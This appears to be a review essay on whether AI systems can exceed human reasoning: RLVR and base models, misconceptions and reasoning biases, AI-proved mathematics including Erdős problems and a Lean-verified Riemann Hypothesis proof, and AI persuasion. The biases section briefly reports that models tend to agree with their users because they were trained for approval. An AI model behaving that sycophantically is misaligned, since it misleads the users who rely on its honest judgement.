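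Midtraining can supply the basis for reinforcement learning when pretraining has not. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computing between midtraining on moderately hard problems and reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem. On the hardest test problems, combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%, and spending most of the computing on reinforcement learning worked best. More midtraining helped on problems only slightly beyond pretraining. The researchers also cite work on full-sized models in which, after midtraining on structured reasoning, Llama models responded to reinforcement learning about as well as stronger Qwen models.

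### What this means for the limit of human text

If the sceptics are right, the base model limits what a system can do, and the base model learned mostly from text that people wrote. RLVR would make the system far more reliable, but adding abilities would take better text or a stronger teacher model. If the sceptics are wrong, a model's own checked attempts are a new source of data, as self-play was for Go, and the supply of human text matters less wherever a program can check the answers.

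These positions are closer than they look, because making a model more reliable at each step of a long solution can give it something close to a new ability. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it completes the proof 82% of the time. The trained model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now usually complete a proof that the base model almost never could. Zhang and colleagues' models improved in a similar way, by combining familiar operations into longer solutions.

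Even if Yue and colleagues' results held for every model, they would not show that AI is limited to human ability, because a base model's limits are not the same as people's. A base model's rare right answers could include an argument that no person has made, and RLVR could find that argument and train the model to produce it often.

It is unclear whether the results of Yue and colleagues hold for the strongest AI systems. Their experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and far less reinforcement learning than the largest developers can afford. AI systems have since proved results that were new to mathematicians, but the companies behind the strongest systems generally keep their base models private, so outsiders can't test whether those base models would solve the same problems given a thousand attempts. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time.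 They suggest that models might go further with better exploration and longer training, or as agents that act over many turns and learn from the results, as Silver and Sutton propose.

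## Whether current models reason like people, and where they exceed them

Calling an AI system's reasoning "human-like" can mean that it makes the mistakes people make, or that it can't do better than people. Either can be true without the other. A system could share popular misconceptions about diet and still prove theorems that no mathematician has proved, or it could make mistakes no person would make and never outperform anyone.

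### Misconceptions learned from text

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. It consists of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and politics. Among the models tested, which included GPT-2 and GPT-3, the best answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models usually do better on other language tests.

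Next-token prediction would produce this pattern, since it rewards a model for repeating common mistakes, and a small model may not have learned a myth well enough to repeat it. Lin and colleagues therefore thought that fine-tuning models with an objective other than imitating web text was a more promising remedy than making them larger.

The researchers chose questions that mislead people, so the 58% doesn't measure how often those models were wrong in ordinary use. The models also did much worse than the people who took the same test, so they were reproducing what people write rather than what a typical person believes. A myth can appear on many web pages even if few readers believe it.

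Later models did better on at least one group of myths. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that people believed such myths more readily than the models did. Books and articles have debunked many of these myths, such as the idea that we use only a tenth of our brains, so the training text probably contained plenty of corrections. A misconception that nobody has corrected in writing would be a harder test.

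### Biases in reasoning

People judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. For example, many people accept the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers" because roses are flowers. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, since the same argument with "dogs" in place of "roses" would conclude that dogs are flowers. Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on logical judgement a content effect.

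*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared models with people on problems of this kind. Both answered more accurately when the subject matter supported the logical inference. The way a model spread its probability over the answers was also related to how long people took to respond.

Studies from 2024 and 2025 still found content effects. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes one in which models preferred plausible conclusions in multiple-choice syllogisms, whether or not the conclusions followed logically, and another that found the same kind of bias across several rules of basic logic.

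Other human errors became rare sooner. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) gave models the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. GPT-3 tended to make these intuitive mistakes, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them. The researchers called the newer models' behaviour "hyperrational".

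Tests of newer models support the same conclusion. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) repeated classic psychological tests on the latest commercial models and no longer found the bias-related errors that earlier studies had reported. Its review of those studies also casts doubt on how human-like the earlier errors were. Many of GPT-3.5's wrong answers came from arithmetic mistakes or followed sound reasoning, and it sometimes gave the right answer after faulty reasoning. People who have worked out the right answer rarely go on to give a different one.

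Passing the classic tests does not show that the biases have gone, because the tests and their answers are all over the web, and a model can pass them while being just as biased on an unfamiliar problem. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of cognitive biases, cites earlier findings that models often keep to what they learned in training when a supplied document contradicts it, and that they attend selectively to evidence for an answer they have already given. People do both, and a puzzle with one famous answer is a poor way to detect either. These habits matter more in practice, for example when an assistant summarises conflicting medical studies.

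The obvious source of human-like biases in models is the human text they are trained on, and *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), which tested 45 models for eight such biases, starts from that explanation. The people who rate models' answers during training can also introduce bias. For example, models tend to agree with their users, and researchers suspected early on that this came from training them for human approval instead of truth.

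It is equally hard to say why some of the biases faded. ChatGPT and GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in their post-training and probably in much of their training text. Today's reasoning models have also had RLVR, which should be especially good at removing mistakes like the one about the ball, since a program can check the answer. But RLVR doesn't directly reward weighing conflicting evidence fairly.

Reinforcement learning can also make written reasoning less like human prose. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning without first training it on worked examples, wrote reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to read. When the company added a reward for keeping to one language, the text became easier to read, but the model solved slightly fewer problems. This is only weak evidence that the reasoning had become less human, because strange prose may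 express ordinary steps of thought.

### Testing models on unsolved problems

Mathematics provides the best evidence on whether AI can exceed people, because mathematicians keep lists of problems that nobody has solved. Tests with known answers can't show as much, since even a perfect score would only match what people had already done. In September 2026 Epoch AI declared its hardest set of these tests, FrontierMath Tier 4, saturated after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, compared with about 5% for the best model in July 2025. AI systems had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, 2026).

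An early claim that a model had solved open math problems was false. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* (2025) explains that the model had found solutions in existing papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, had listed them as open only because he didn't know of a solution.

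In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved an Erdős problem more or less on its own. The mathematician Terence Tao confirmed this but warned against reading much into it, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* (2026). The problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and one that has been open for 50 years may never have attracted a serious attempt. Tao estimated that AI tools could solve only one or two per cent of the open problems with minimal human help.

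In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946 and concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a flat surface. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that human researchers adapted the technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. Bloom had criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI progress, partly because many of the solved ones were obscure, but he makes an exception for this problem and two others. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), all three were famous and the subject of numerous papers, and their solution was a watershed for AI in mathematics.

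According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tao complains that when companies announce successes, they don't report failures, rarely say what a result cost, and don't show how much mathematicians guided the system. It can also be unclear how much of a solution had already been published.

Epoch AI designed a benchmark to deal with most of these complaints. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his website, looking for the hardest and most interesting. Each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no human help. It has to write its proof in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used. A program then checks that the model has proved or disproved exactly the right statement.

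Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch then reran Astra with bigger budgets and different set-ups, which brought its total to five.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
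| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These results are better than human in the sense that no one had solved any of the five problems. They were also rare, since Epoch made another 172 attempts at the remaining problems and all of them failed. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because turning a proof into Lean can be harder than finding it. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

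Progress since then has been fast. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had a solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026). That count includes any solutions people found without AI, but many of the 17 solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, mostly the work of a model it had not released. IBTimes Australia reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group solves one problem, the model solved about 9% of them, although OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. The manuscripts include claimed solutions to several famous problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science.

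Most of these are still claims. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

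A result with a Lean proof may still be unimportant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Even so, 42% of the 372 groups would be more than 150 results with a Lean proof, and only a few would need to be important to show that AI can exceed people in mathematics.

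### The Riemann Hypothesis

A much more famous result followed in November. The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If it is true, a standard formula for estimating the number of primes up to $x$ is wrong by no more than roughly $x^{1/2}$, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed a weaker version, sometimes called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which replaces $1/2$ with $7/8$. For $x=10^{24}$, the error could reach about $10^{12}$ under the full hypothesis and $10^{21}$ under the weaker one.

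On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how people who had no part in the proof checked it within a day. Dozens of them compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem was the Riemann Hypothesis and not just a similar statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted every step.

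The communities have full confidence in the proof, but nobody yet understands it. Buzzard, who helped to verify it, told Hindustan Times in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that "we just don't know what the proof is". Claude's own description in ordinary language runs to more than a quarter of a million pages, and Alpöge decided it was too unreadable to publish. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, calls the announcement historic in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) and says its rules require broad acceptance based on understanding as well as correctness.

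In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the mathematician Kit Yates compares the proof to AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol. He thinks people will remember it as the moment AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. The comparison is fair for proving theorems. But mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and invent concepts that explain why a theorem is true, and it is too early to say how good AI is at either.

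### New ideas or new combinations

These results show that a system which starts from human text can do better than the best person on some questions. It is harder to judge whether they go beyond people's pooled knowledge. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis uses many things people had already toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. That resembles Don Swanson's work on fish oil, on a much larger scale. Keating's first impression is that the proof of the full hypothesis has "completely different ingredients". His Oxford colleague James Maynard says it's too early to tell how much of that proof is new theory and how much is existing technique.

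Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this is hard to settle even for a single problem. A famous conjecture can turn out to need only a small change to a known method, and experts may take a long time to tell an important new idea from a repackaged old one.

In mathematics the distinction may also matter less. Every theorem follows from axioms that people wrote down long ago. If pooled knowledge includes everything that follows from what people know, it includes the Riemann Hypothesis, if it can be proved, and a model limited to that knowledge could still prove any theorem. But in medicine or physics, a system may need an observation that nobody has made.

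### Work that no program can check

Proofs are unusually easy to score, so AI's lead may disappear where scoring is harder. Mathematics allows a comparison because the same systems have to find proofs and also explain them, and explanations are harder to score. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

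In the second round of First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, mathematicians supplied ten problems they had solved but not published. Thirty referees reviewed 39 solutions from four AI systems without knowing which system wrote each one. They considered novelty, clarity and citations as well as correctness. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution received a passing grade. So AI can produce proofs that satisfy experts, but these problems had short proofs that people had already found.

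Open-ended research has gone less well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result. There were only two cases, and the judges were expert but perhaps not impartial, since they had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the outcome fits the earlier study of 936 AI agents, whose research projects introduced something new far less often than human papers did.

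Persuasion is a more surprising case, because AI seems to exceed people at it even though no program can verify an argument's appeal. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The work is a preprint, but these experts are a demanding comparison.

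The result counts against the view that AI can exceed people only where answers can be checked automatically. It is less of a problem for Silver and Sutton's argument that raters limit a model to strategies they can appreciate. In persuasion, appealing to people is nearly the whole aim, so a rater's approval is a fairly good measure of success. A persuasive system may also not need a new kind of reasoning. A debater can't remember every relevant fact and every argument that has worked on someone with similar doubts, but a model trained on much of the web might come close. And a persuasive argument can be false, so being better at persuasion doesn't imply better judgement.

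ARC-AGI-3 consists of small game-like environments without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules by trying things. People find this easy and can solve every environment, so the test can show whether AI matches people but not whether it exceeds them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5% when it came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. These scores show AI catching up with people on unfamiliar tasks, and perhaps matching them.

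AI's clearest victories seem to be in fields where answers can be checked, partly because victories are easier to recognise there. Mathematicians used Lean to confirm a proof that none of them understood. If a model wrote a better history of the First World War than any historian's, historians might disagree for years about whether it was better, because they would have no such check. A lack of proven superhuman results in history or strategy is therefore weaker evidence of a limit than it would be in mathematics.

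### Which part of training produced these abilities

The companies' best systems started with human text, then went through a lot of further training on data that is mostly secret. Their results show that a system that starts from human text can sometimes exceed people, but they don't rule out a limit on pretraining alone, because all of these systems had further training.

Memorised solutions can't explain the results on Epoch's problems. Epoch AI notes that all 68 problems were still open in August, and that as of late October, the latest published knowledge cut-off of any model it had tested was June 2026. But the model could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, run calculations, delegate work to copies of itself, and use Lean to find out which steps failed. A system that tries something, reads the error message and tries again is learning from experience within a single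 attempt, even though its weights don't change.

Human help also makes the most famous results harder to interpret. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a related but easier theorem. That proof used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that he found a chain of transformations to replace it and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in them. Because an expert chose a promising approach, it is unclear whether Claude would have found the proof with a less knowledgeable partner.

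Credit for another result is in dispute. In September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Epoch's smaller results are more useful for this question because no mathematician guided the model during its attempts.

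Even there, the roles of pretraining and reinforcement learning remain unknown. A developer could investigate them by giving the base model behind GPT-6 Astra the five Erdős problems that Astra solved, with the same tools and thousands of attempts. Checking the proofs in Lean would exclude the lucky guesses that make pass@k hard to interpret on contests with whole-number answers. A single success would show that the base model could already reach that proof. If every attempt failed, the later training probably added something, although the base model might also have failed because it never learned to use the tools. At Epoch's limit of $300 per attempt, 1,000 attempts at all five problems would cost up to $1.5 million, which a company of OpenAI's size could afford.
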